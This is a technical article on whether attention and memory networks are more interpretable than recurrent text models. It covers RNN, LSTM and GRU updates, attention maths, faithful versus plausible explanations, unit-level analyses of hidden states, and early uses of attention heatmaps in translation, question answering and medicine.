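# Attention and memory networks as more interpretable successors to recurrent text models

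## What do recurrent networks and attention compute, and what counts as an explanation?

A recurrent neural network processes text one word at a time and carries forward a vector, a list of numbers, as its only record of the text so far. Until 2017 these networks were the leading neural method for translation and many other language tasks, but they are hard to understand because the vector means nothing to a human reader. Between 2014 and 2016 researchers added attention and external memory, mainly to make the networks more accurate. Both additions also produce weights that a person can match to the input. Attention gives a weight to every input word, and a memory network gives one to every stored sentence. Many researchers took these weights to show why the model produced its output. Whether they were right depends on how the weights enter the computation and on what we require of an explanation.

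### The recurrent update

A network cannot calculate with words directly, so it first looks up a vector for each one. Write $x_t$ for the vector of the $t$-th word and $h_t$ for the hidden state, the record that the network holds after that word. The whole method is then one line:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The network applies the same function $f$ at every position. In its simplest form, given in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014), $f$ multiplies the word vector and the old hidden state each by its own matrix of learned numbers, adds the results, and squashes every entry into the range from 0 to 1. A final layer turns the hidden state into a probability for each possible answer. The hidden state has the same length after five words as after a thousand, and the network never goes back to an earlier word, so it can't recover anything that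 the update overwrites.

Distant words also make training difficult. Training adjusts the matrices using gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a number inside the network changed slightly. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) gives the example of a network with a single hidden unit that feeds back into itself with weight $w$. The influence of an input $k$ steps back scales with $w^k$, so after fifty words a weight of 0.9 leaves about half of one percent of the original influence, while a weight of 1.1 increases it more than a hundredfold. Shrinkage is more common with the usual squashing functions. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem, and it leaves the network with almost no signal about how to treat words far back in the text.

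Gates are the standard remedy. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed afresh at each word from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$, which multiplies some other vector entry by entry. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, keeps an internal state $s_t$ alongside $h_t$. In its modern form the update runs

$$s_t = f_t \odot s_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(s_t)$$

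where $g_t$ is new content computed from the current word, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are the forget, input and output gates (the letter $f$ has changed its job here). With the forget gate at 1 and the input gate at 0, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, the internal state passes to the next word unchanged, and it can go on doing so indefinitely. The output gate lets the network hold something in store without letting it affect the output yet. An LSTM thus carries two vectors forward, and the pair does the work that $h$ alone does in a plain network.

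Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed a simpler unit, later called the gated recurrent unit (GRU). It has two gates and no separate internal state. The update gate $z_t$ mixes the old state with a candidate state $\tilde{h}_t$, $h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$, and a reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. (Some later papers swap $z_t$ and $1 - z_t$, which confuses people comparing formulas but doesn't change what the unit can do.) The gates were essential, since the team could not get a meaningful result with an ordinary tanh unit.

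### One vector for a whole sentence

The same paper introduced the encoder-decoder. One recurrent network, the encoder, processes the source sentence, and its last hidden state, a vector of a thousand numbers, serves as a summary of the whole sentence. A second network, the decoder, generates the translation word by word from that summary. This is reasonable for an eight-word sentence, but in a fifty-word sentence the subject, the verb, two subordinate clauses and a proper name all have to fit into the same thousand numbers.

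In a follow-up, *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) measured how much this harms translation. They scored English-to-French translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards overlap with a human translation. Their encoder-decoder scored 20.99 on sentences of 10 to 20 words but 13.92 on sentences of all lengths. Moses, a conventional system that translates phrase by phrase, scored 32.00 and 33.30 on the same two sets, so the long sentences were not harder for every system. One long sentence concerned rules that keep cannabis businesses away from schools and playgrounds, but the network's French version was about the rights of the child and a blood-collection company. The team's explanation was that a fixed-length vector has too little capacity, so the network may "sacrifice" some topics to keep others.

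That explanation is probably right, but the figures exaggerate the effect. The network was trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, and its vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words per language, so longer sentences were more likely to contain an unknown word. On sentences without unknown words, the gap between short sentences and all sentences falls from about 7 points to 3.6.

But Sutskever and colleagues also passed on a single fixed vector, a larger one of 8,000 numbers from a four-layer LSTM, and their system did well on long sentences. They fed in the source sentence backwards, which raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6. Reversal puts the first source words next to the first words of the translation, which apparently makes training much easier, although the team had no complete explanation. So part of the trouble with long sentences was difficulty in training, which had little to do with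 the vector's capacity. WildML's tutorial *Attention and Memory in Deep Learning and NLP* calls reversal a "hack" and notes that it could worsen results for a language such as Japanese, where the last word may decide the first word of the English. *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) compared much deeper networks and found that the version without attention improved at nearly every sentence length but still fell behind the version with attention on the longest sentences.

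### Attention, step by step

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) removed the bottleneck by keeping all the encoder's hidden states instead of only the last one. Its encoder runs one recurrent network from left to right and another from right to left, and joins their hidden states at word $j$ into a vector $h_j$. This vector corresponds to word $j$ but also carries information about the words around it. The added context is useful for translation, but it makes an attention weight on $h_j$ harder to interpret as a weight on word $j$.

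Attention combines these vectors with the help of a query $q$, a vector that represents what the model is working on at the moment. In translation the query is the decoder's hidden state just before the next output word; in question answering it can be a vector for the question. The model compares the query with each $h_j$ and computes a score $e_j$. It then turns the scores into attention weights with a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one:

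$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

Finally, the model takes the weighted average $c = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j$ and uses that vector in its prediction. A translation model repeats these steps for every word it produces, so a 50-word sentence with a 50-word translation yields 2,500 weights.

Only the score leaves room for choice. Bahdanau and colleagues used a small neural network, which gives additive attention:

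$$e_j = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_j + W_2 q)$$

Here $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, tried simpler scores, among them the plain dot product $e_j = h_j^\top q$, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when the vectors point in similar directions. The form in use since 2017 divides this by the square root of the vectors' length $m$:

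$$e_j = \frac{h_j^\top q}{\sqrt{m}}$$

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey, reports that additive and dot-product attention generally give the same results and that dot-product attention is faster.

If the words in the film review "dull slow film" have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the words' vectors were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), their weighted average would be about (0.76, 0.33), and the rest of the model would work from those two numbers. In a heatmap where darker shading marks higher weights, "dull" would be darkest and "film" almost white.

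Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. No weight is ever exactly zero. Doubling the latter scores to 4, 2 and 0 sharpens the weights to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. This is why the dot-product formula divides by a square root. Long vectors tend to have large dot products, which put nearly all the weight on one position and make the gradients too small for training to progress.

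The scoring function trains with the rest of the model, without being given correct weights, and the only goal is a better translation or label. Attention was a clear success by that standard. In Bahdanau and colleagues' experiments with training sentences of up to 50 words, the model without attention scored 17.82 and the model with attention scored 26.75. An attention model trained on sentences of up to 30 words still scored 21.50. In one long test sentence, a doctor may admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The model without attention translated this as "based on his state of health", while the model with attention kept the whole clause.

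Memory networks apply the same arithmetic to a store of separate vectors, often one per sentence, and may read from it several times before answering. The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, drops recurrence altogether. In its layers, the vector at every position supplies a query, a key and a value. The model compares each query with the keys at positions in the same text to get weights, then uses those weights to average the values. In the formulas above, $h_j$ serves as both key and value. An attention head is one such set of queries, keys and values, with its own learned matrices and weights. The 2017 model had eight heads in each of its eighteen attention layers, or 144 in all. Current language models descend from this design.

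### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones, a distinction much later work relies on. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other.

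A model's explanation of its own arithmetic can be plausible without being faithful. When asked how it added two numbers, Anthropic's model Claude describes the school method of adding the columns and carrying the one. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic’s Claude Thinks*, a newsletter article on research into the model, reports that Claude instead computes the sum along parallel paths of approximation. Claude learned to explain addition from human writing, and learned separately how to do it.

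An example of the reverse case is a classifier from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) that sorts internet posts into atheism and Christianity. The paper introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on nearby inputs.

*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) retells an example in which the classifier gives one post a 0.58 probability of atheism. LIME indicates that deleting the word "Posting" would lower this to 0.43. "Posting" comes from the e-mail header and has nothing to do with religion, but it appears in 21.6% of the training examples and only twice in the Christian class, so it strongly predicts atheism in these data. Readers would not accept the word as a reason for the label, but LIME's explanation fairly describes what influenced the classifier. For deciding whether to trust the system, this explanation is also more useful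 than one that merely sounds reasonable.

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes an experiment that repeatedly removed the least important word from an input as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. Often only one or two words were left, which made no sense to a human reader, but the models were no less confident than before.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that shows users a heatmap beside each answer. The heatmap highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking heatmaps would accompany correct answers, even though every heatmap would be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that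 the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any other, including when the model uses attention.

Researchers agree less on what those tests should be. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers measure proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a stricter definition for explanations that score parts of the input. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the input, and the interventions must be of a kind that training has prepared the model for. Allowing a tolerance fits Jacovi and Goldberg's conclusion that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a single counterexample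 is weak grounds for rejecting a method.

### Gradient and leave-one-out importance

To test attention weights one needs some other estimate of how much each word matters. Two importance measures do most of this work.

Gradient importance measures how much the model's output $\hat{y}$ would change if the vector $x_t$ for word $t$ changed by a tiny amount. It is the size of the derivative $\partial \hat{y} / \partial x_t$. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) was an early application to text. Leave-one-out importance is a cruder measure of how far the output moves when word $t$ is deleted and the model is run again. If the deletion changes the top-ranked answer, it has caused a decision flip. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied leave-one-out deletion to single words, phrases and units inside the network.

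*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) uses both measures, and its definitions matter for later results. For leave-one-out, it adds up the absolute changes in all the answer probabilities and halves the sum. In the "Posting" example, the probability of atheism would fall by 0.15 and that of Christianity would rise by 0.15, so the importance would be 0.15. For gradients, it holds the attention weights fixed, so the measure misses any effect a word has by changing those weights. Leave-one-out includes that effect because it reruns the whole model.

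Neither measure is ground truth about a model. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) explains that gradients suffer from saturation, meaning they can come close to zero when a model fits its data well. For example, if a classifier converts a total score of 6 into a probability of 0.998, the slope at that point is about 0.002, so every word looks unimportant, including the ones that raised the score to 6. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient over a series of inputs between a baseline and the real input, then multiplying that average by the difference between the two. Another common variant multiplies the plain gradient by the input vector. This moves the measure from sensitivity towards the word's actual contribution, but it doesn't fix saturation because it still uses the near-zero gradient.

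Deleting a word may leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data, and *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) warns that the model's reaction may then reflect the oddness of the input more than the importance of the word. Leave-one-out deletion also underestimates the importance of words that repeat the same evidence. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", deleting either one may leave the prediction unchanged. Jain and Wallace concede that their measures are not sufficient to interpret a model, but they use them because each has a known meaning, which attention weights lack.

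### Two claims about attention and memory

Praise for attention and memory often combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that these devices are easier to inspect than a hidden state. A hidden state is a row of a thousand unlabelled numbers, whereas every attention weight has a word attached to it and every memory slot may hold a known sentence. Vaswani and colleagues made this claim cautiously, writing that attention "could yield more interpretable models" as a side benefit. In the terms used in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019), this would be a claim about transparency, which concerns what is happening inside a model. Because the claim is comparative, it depends as much on how well researchers can read hidden states as on what attention offers.

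The other claim is that the weights explain predictions, meaning that the words with high weights are responsible for the output. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) separates the two claims. It accepts that attention scores provide partial transparency, but treats whether high weights lead the model to its prediction as a further question. Only experiments that change or remove something can answer that question. In the three-word review, the weight of 0.67 on "dull" exactly records one step of the calculation, but the model might still call the review negative if "dull" were deleted.

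## How much can be read from a recurrent hidden state?

Those who argue that attention is the more readable design assume that hidden states are opaque. Between 2015 and 2020, several groups tested that assumption by analyzing trained recurrent networks. They could read a good deal from the hidden states, but doing so took far more work than reading an attention heatmap.

A recurrent hidden state is hard to read partly because the network spreads information over all the entries, or units, of the state vector. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports that almost every unit changes with each word, and that a single unit may respond strongly to many different words. So most units don't correspond to one word or one idea. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan,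 Williams and colleagues, 2019) plots all the units of an LSTM over the first 150 words of a review and calls the curves inscrutable.

Overwriting makes matters worse. To find out what became of an early word, a reader has to follow it through hundreds of updates.

### Units with a recognisable job

The most direct method is to look at the values of individual units as the network reads text. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. They printed passages of text and coloured each character by the value of one unit. One unit's value started high on each line and fell slowly until the line break, which in the novel came about every 70 characters. Other units switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments in the code, or inside the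 brackets after an "if". The quotation unit stayed on for some 230 characters, although training had passed gradients back over only 100 characters at a time. They guessed that such units first develop on short passages and then also work on longer ones.

The network's predictions are consistent with this. The LSTM predicted line breaks and closing brackets much better than a model that sees only the previous 20 characters. But the group didn't switch any unit off, so the coloured text shows only that a unit's value matches a pattern, not whether the network needed that unit to predict the next character.

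Most units had no such pattern. Karpathy roughly estimated that 5% were interpretable, while *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models* (Krakovna and Doshi-Velez, 2016) put the share in the same work at around 10%. The label a researcher gives a unit can also be wrong. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes a "horse racing" unit that researchers found responded to racing in general when they generated new contexts for it.

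Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. They trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next character (strictly, the next byte). They then fitted a simple classifier that labels a review positive or negative from the network's final state, with a penalty that favours using few units. A threshold on the one sentiment unit classified 92.30% of film reviews from the site IMDB correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. The network had received no sentiment labels in training, and the team was not certain why the information was concentrated in one unit.

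They also held the unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. The reviews came out positive or negative to match, though some of the negative ones contained positive sentences. This is better evidence than coloured text because it shows that the unit affects the output. The accuracy figures are easier to over-interpret, because comparing one unit with all 4,096 can't rule out that the same information is also spread across the other 4,095.

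Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied how an LSTM matches a verb to a distant subject. The network had 1,300 units and was trained to predict the next word on Wikipedia. After "the boys near the car", it should give "greet" a higher probability than "greets", even though the nearest noun is singular. The team set each unit to zero in turn and counted how often the network still preferred the right verb. Two units had exceptionally large effects. The table gives accuracy in percent, and a dash marks a drop of less than 10%.

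| Sentence type | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the **boys** near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the **boys** near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the **boy** near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the **boy** near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| the **boy** greets | 100 | – | – |

Guessing would score 50%. So when the two nouns differ in number, the network depends on unit 776 for plural subjects and on unit 988 for singular ones.

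The team could also explain how these units work, using the LSTM's gates. At the subject, the input gate opens and the unit stores the noun's number. The forget gate then stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so "car" cannot overwrite the number stored from "boys". Another unit, 1150, appears to control this. Its value is positive from the subject to the verb and drops just afterwards, even when a clause with its own verb comes in between. Its exceptionally strong connections to the two number units push their forget gates open and their input gates shut.

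This was about as complete an account as anyone had given of a mechanism inside a recurrent language model, but it covers only the hard cases. Removing any single unit did little damage when the subject was close to the verb, because the network stores the subject's number both in a pair of units that a person can read and, for a short time, across the other units. A linear classifier trained on those other units could detect the subject's number for several words but failed at the next noun, because they encode the number of the latest noun.

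### A state that moves along a line

Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied how the whole hidden state changes, rather than studying single units. They trained four kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs and GRUs, to label reviews as positive or negative. In their main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the state. In an untrained network, the variation was spread over many more directions.

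They then looked for fixed points, which are states that the update leaves almost unchanged when there is no input:

$$h^* \approx f(h^*, 0)$$

They found these points by starting from states that the network had visited and adjusting each one until $h$ and $f(h, 0)$ were nearly equal. This gave about 500 points for each type of network. The points lay along a line in the direction that the final layer uses to separate positive from negative. A word such as "great" pushes the state towards one end, "horrible" pushes it towards the other, and neutral words hardly move it. Researchers call this a line attractor because a state that strays from the line drifts back to it.

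A calculation near the fixed points shows how long the effect of a word lasts. Close to $h^*$, the update is roughly linear:

$$\Delta h_t \approx J_{\text{rec}}\, \Delta h_{t-1} + J_{\text{inp}}\, x_t$$

Here $\Delta h$ is the distance from the fixed point, and the two matrices $J$ hold the derivatives of $f$ with respect to the old state and the new word. A word read $k$ steps before the end contributes $J_{\text{rec}}^k J_{\text{inp}}\, x_t$ to the final state. The factor $J_{\text{rec}}^k$ corresponds to $w^k$ in the vanishing gradient problem, but with a separate shrinkage factor $\lambda$ for each of many directions. In a direction with factor $\lambda$, an effect lasts for about $1/|\ln \lambda|$ words, which is about 10 words for 0.9 and 1,000 for 0.999. In the Yelp LSTM, effects lasted about 1,000 words in the slowest direction, about 100 in the next two, and less in the rest. An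 average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end little remains of the opening except its contribution to a running total. The team concluded that in nearly all cases the networks were counting positive and negative words.

That is a very simple description, but the task was also simple. A bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, scored 93.4% on Yelp, against 95.1% for the LSTM and 95.8% for the GRU. On IMDB reviews it scored 88.5% and beat all four recurrent networks. Counting words works well on these reviews, so it is not very surprising that a network trained on them learns to do it.

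Counting positive and negative words also cannot handle "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) examines what the first analysis missed. Shuffling the words of the test reviews lowered a GRU's accuracy by about 4%, nearly to the level of a bag-of-words model, so word order accounted for most of the network's advantage over that model. Words such as "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line, where the network responds differently to the next words. After "not", for example, "bad" counts as more positive than it otherwise would. The state returns to the line within five to ten words.

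These excursions don't show up in the two directions where the state varies most, so a plot of those directions can look complete yet omit the computation that distinguishes the network from a bag-of-words model. The pair found the excursions only by measuring how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's sensitivity to the words that followed. (The same search also picked out "two" and "poisoning", which are harder to explain.) Adding such effects to the bag-of-words model recovered more than 90% of the recurrent network's advantage over it.

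Other tasks produce different shapes. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) found that the state moves within a triangle when the network sorts news articles into three categories, and that in general $N$ unordered categories require $N-1$ dimensions. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) applies the same approach to networks that sort requests by what the user wants. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025), the states follow orbits sustained by noise.

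### Decoders, clusters and simpler models

The line analysis works when a network has one narrow task. For networks with broader tasks, researchers built tools that examine the hidden state without assuming in advance what it contains.

One tool is a decoder, a second network that tries to recover past input from the state (unrelated to the decoder in a translation model). Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018), in *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, froze a character-level network and trained one decoder to name the character read one step earlier, another for two steps earlier, and so on. The decoders' accuracies show how much the state retains at each distance. Recall fell steadily with distance and improved with larger states. It also differed between letters. Oddly, the network was poor at predicting "q" but its state kept a comparatively strong trace of it, while the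 reverse was true for "y".

A decoder can fail to extract information that is present in a hidden state because the information is too tangled for it. Koppula and colleagues generally needed decoders with at least as many parameters as the recurrent part they were examining. Even when a decoder succeeds, the network may not use the information it found. Karpathy and colleagues found that if their LSTM failed to predict the letters of "Mary" the first time, it almost always failed on the same letters when the name appeared again a few words later, so any trace the first "Mary" left in the state did not help with the second. They suggested letting the network attend to recent text, as memory networks do.

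Ming and colleagues built RNNVis, a visual tool based on a table of words and units. Each entry is the average change in a unit when the network reads a given word. A co-clustering algorithm then sorts rows and columns together, so that groups of units line up with groups of words that affect them in similar ways. In an LSTM trained to predict the next word, prepositions ended up in one group and modal verbs such as "would" and "could" in another. *LSTMVis* (2016) instead lets a user pick a phrase and search for similar patterns of hidden states elsewhere in the text.

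RNNVis helped an expert debug a small sentiment network. The expert noticed that "bad" and "worst" were missing from the group of negative words, because the training data had about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the team balanced the data and retrained the network, both words appeared and test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%, though the balancing may also have changed the test set. The averages in the table hide context, however, since a word can have opposite effects in two sentences and an average effect near zero.

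Krakovna and Doshi-Velez tried to replace some of the unreadable state with a hidden Markov model. This kind of model treats text as a sequence of moves between a few discrete states, each with its own probabilities for the next state and the next character. With 10 or 20 states, a person can colour the text by state and see that one marks spaces and another punctuation. The pair first fitted a 20-state model to the hidden states of a trained LSTM. On Shakespeare, this model gave the correct next character a typical probability of about 6.5%, slightly worse than a 10-state model fitted directly to the text. It was readable but had lost most of the LSTM's ability to predict text.

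Their other approach was to train the Markov model first and add a small LSTM to fill in what it missed. With a five-unit LSTM, this hybrid raised the typical probability from 9% to 10%. As the LSTM grew, the benefit shrank and the readable part mattered less to the predictions.

### From reading a state to explaining a prediction

These findings cover only a small share of the units in a hidden state. Radford and colleagues identified one unit out of 4,096. Lakretz and colleagues described three out of 1,300 in detail and ten more in outline. The line accounts for most of the variation in a sentiment network, but a language model's state has to support every kind of prediction at once, and none of these studies fully explains such a state.

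The work also depended on knowing what to look for. Removing unit 988 made little difference on ordinary sentences from a corpus, so Lakretz and colleagues could find it only with sentences written for the purpose. Newer tools that translate activations into text may save some of this work.

Explaining a single prediction is harder still. One method, which Ming and colleagues used as the basis of their tool, splits the final score for an answer into the changes that happened at each word:

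$$u^\top h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} u^\top (h_t - h_{t-1})$$

Here $u$ holds the final layer's weights for that answer, and the state starts at zero. The sum is exact, but it may credit the wrong words. If "awful" lowers the score for "positive" and the effect then fades over the next ten words, the formula counts the fading as positive evidence from those ten words, whatever they are.

The linear approximation by Maheswaranathan and colleagues gives a cleaner split because each word has a separate effect. Its error is about 10% for a single step, but the errors accumulate over a review, and the approximation classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM. An explanation that is exact for the approximation would therefore be unreliable for the LSTM.

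Even a well-understood unit may not explain a particular output. Lakretz and colleagues found that the two number units were almost always right, even in sentences where the network chose the wrong verb. They suspected interference from the units that track the latest noun. Someone who read only units 776 and 988 in such a sentence would correctly report a plural subject but could not tell why the network preferred "greets".

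## Why were attention weights taken to show a model's reasons?

Researchers had to do a good deal of experimental work to interpret a recurrent hidden state. An attention heatmap needs no such work, because the model computes the weights with every prediction. Many researchers came to believe that these weights explain predictions, and they had better arguments for this than convenience.

### The argument for attention

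The best argument is that the model uses attention weights to compute its output. Researchers calculate gradient and leave-one-out scores separately, after the model is trained, and those scores may misdescribe it. In a text classifier with one attention layer just before the output, the final layer receives only the weighted average $c = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j$ from the text, and a vector $h_j$ with a weight $\alpha_j$ near zero adds almost nothing to that average. Bibal and colleagues point out that the model learns these weights to improve accuracy anyway, so researchers would not need an additional tool if the weights also worked as explanations.

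The weights are also easy to read, since each one belongs to a word in the input. In *Interpretability via attentional and memory-based interfaces, using TensorFlow*, an O'Reilly tutorial for programmers, Mohandas (2017) recommends attention for these reasons, describing it as very simple to add and writing that it "can offer transparency and interpretability to our complex models". Mohandas concedes that adding attention increases the computation needed to run a model, but once a model has attention, looking at the weights takes no extra computation.

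Machine translation supplied a precedent. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, explains that older phrase-based systems build each phrase of the translation from one phrase of the source, so the links between them, called a word alignment, show where each piece of the output came from. The survey calls it "tempting" to read attention weights the same way, although a neural decoder builds every output word from a blend of all the source vectors. The decoder also uses its hidden state and the word it has just produced, and attention weights don't measure how much those contributed.

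The vocabulary probably helped too. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that the decoder decides which parts of the sentence to pay attention to. Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, gave an LSTM attention over the words it had already processed. They illustrated this with the sentence "The FBI is chasing a criminal on the run", shading the earlier words by weight, and called the current word "fixated", a term from research on eye movements. This language makes a heatmap look like a record of someone reading, but it isn't evidence that the model works that way.

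### From translation to medicine

Bahdanau and colleagues called the weights an "intuitive way to inspect" how a translation corresponds to its source, and they printed heatmaps for four sentences. In one, the model translates "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", and the highest weights run backwards through the English phrase, as French word order requires. In another, it translates "the man" as "l'homme", and it puts weight on both "the" and "man" while producing "l'". French has several words for "the", and the choice depends on the next word, so the weights seem to show what determined the model's choice. Three of the four sentences were drawn at random, so the examples were not simply hand-picked successes. But four is a small sample, and the team judged the heatmaps by eye.

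In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) made a stronger claim for question answering, writing that attention let them visualise the model's "inference process". They made questions from CNN and Daily Mail articles by removing one name from each bullet point in the articles' summaries. They also replaced all names with codes such as "ent23" so that a model could not answer from general knowledge. Their Attentive Reader runs LSTMs over the article in both directions and uses a vector for the question as the attention query.

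One question asked for the name of a "deceased sailor" who left behind a wife. The article said that someone "was killed" and, a sentence later, that "he was identified" as ent23. The model answered correctly, and the team printed the heatmap to illustrate how it had connected the two statements. They also used heatmaps to explain mistakes, and suggested that the word "claims" near a wrong name had misled the model in one case. Deleting "claims" and running the model again would have tested this guess.

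The same paper contains better evidence that attention matters. The team also trained a version that gave every word in the article the same weight. It answered 39.4% of the CNN questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for the Attentive Reader and 57.0% for a deep LSTM without attention. Choosing the most frequent name not already in the question scored 39.3%, so the network with equal weights did only about as well as a crude rule. This shows that the model needs unequal weights to do well in general, but not that the darkest words in a given heatmap determined the model's answer. Hermann and colleagues warned that each vector also carries information from distant parts of the article.

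Yang and colleagues (2016) extended the approach to classifying whole documents. Their network computes one set of weights over the words in each sentence and another over the sentences, so a reader can look first for the sentences that counted most in a review and then for the words that counted most within them.

In medicine, interpretability became a main purpose of the design. In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) set out to predict heart failure from patients' records. They argued that ordinary attention was not interpretable enough because, in a recurrent model, the vector for one hospital visit already contains information from other visits. In RETAIN, the vector for visit $j$ depends only on the diagnoses, drugs and procedures recorded at that visit. Two recurrent networks instead produce the weights, reading the visits from latest to earliest. One gives each visit a single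 attention weight $\alpha_j$, and the other gives it a vector $\beta_j$ of numbers between −1 and 1, which scales each entry of the visit's vector separately.

This design makes it possible to split the prediction exactly. If $e_k$ is the learned vector for medical code $k$, and $w$ holds the final layer's weights, then a code recorded at visit $j$ contributes

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, w^\top (\beta_j \odot e_k)$$

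The model adds these contributions to a constant and converts the resulting score into a probability of heart failure. Because $\alpha_j$ is always positive, it cannot show on its own whether a visit raises or lowers the predicted risk. Even for a visit with a high weight, that depends on $\beta_j$, $e_k$ and $w$. Ordinary attention weights have the same limitation, since a dark word in a heatmap may count for or against the answer.

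RETAIN predicted heart failure almost as accurately as a recurrent network without attention. Choi and colleagues tested the models on 3,884 patients with heart failure and 28,903 without, and measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. RETAIN scored 0.8705 and the recurrent network 0.8706, while logistic regression on counts of medical codes scored 0.7900.

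The evidence for interpretability was much weaker, since it came from one patient, who had long-standing skin problems, then heart problems, and then a diagnosis of heart failure. The skin codes contributed little to the prediction and the recent heart codes contributed a lot, as a doctor would expect. When the team reversed the order of the visits, the predicted risk fell from about 25% to 9%. When they instead added two heart drugs to the record, it fell from about 25% to about 22%, which they took to suggest that proper medication can reduce a patient's risk. But the experiment changed only the record, so it can't show what the drugs would do for the patient.

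RETAIN's exact formula fully explains the model's last step, but not how the model arrives at the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The formula holds them fixed, although both come from recurrent networks that read the whole record. Deleting a code would also change the weights on other visits, so the prediction may not fall by the amount the formula assigns to that code.

Mullenbach and colleagues (2018) went further in checking their explanations. Their model assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital notes and uses attention to pick out a short passage supporting each code. They asked a physician to judge how informative these passages were. An expert's opinion is stronger evidence than the developers' own impression of a few heatmaps, but it is still evidence that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful.

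By 2017 the idea had reached working programmers. A tutorial by Mohandas showed how to add attention to a GRU that classifies film reviews. (The "memory" in the tutorial's title is only the decoder's previous hidden state, so memory networks need a separate discussion.) The weights were equal at the start of training and later concentrated on strongly worded passages, while the blank symbols that pad short reviews received almost no weight. The ends of reviews nearly always received a lot of weight, which Mohandas attributed to people summing up their opinion there. That may be right, but a GRU's last vectors also carry information about the rest of the review, so a classifier might put weight on them even if the closing sentence were uninformative. Mohandas admitted that the model was not trivial to interpret "even with attention".

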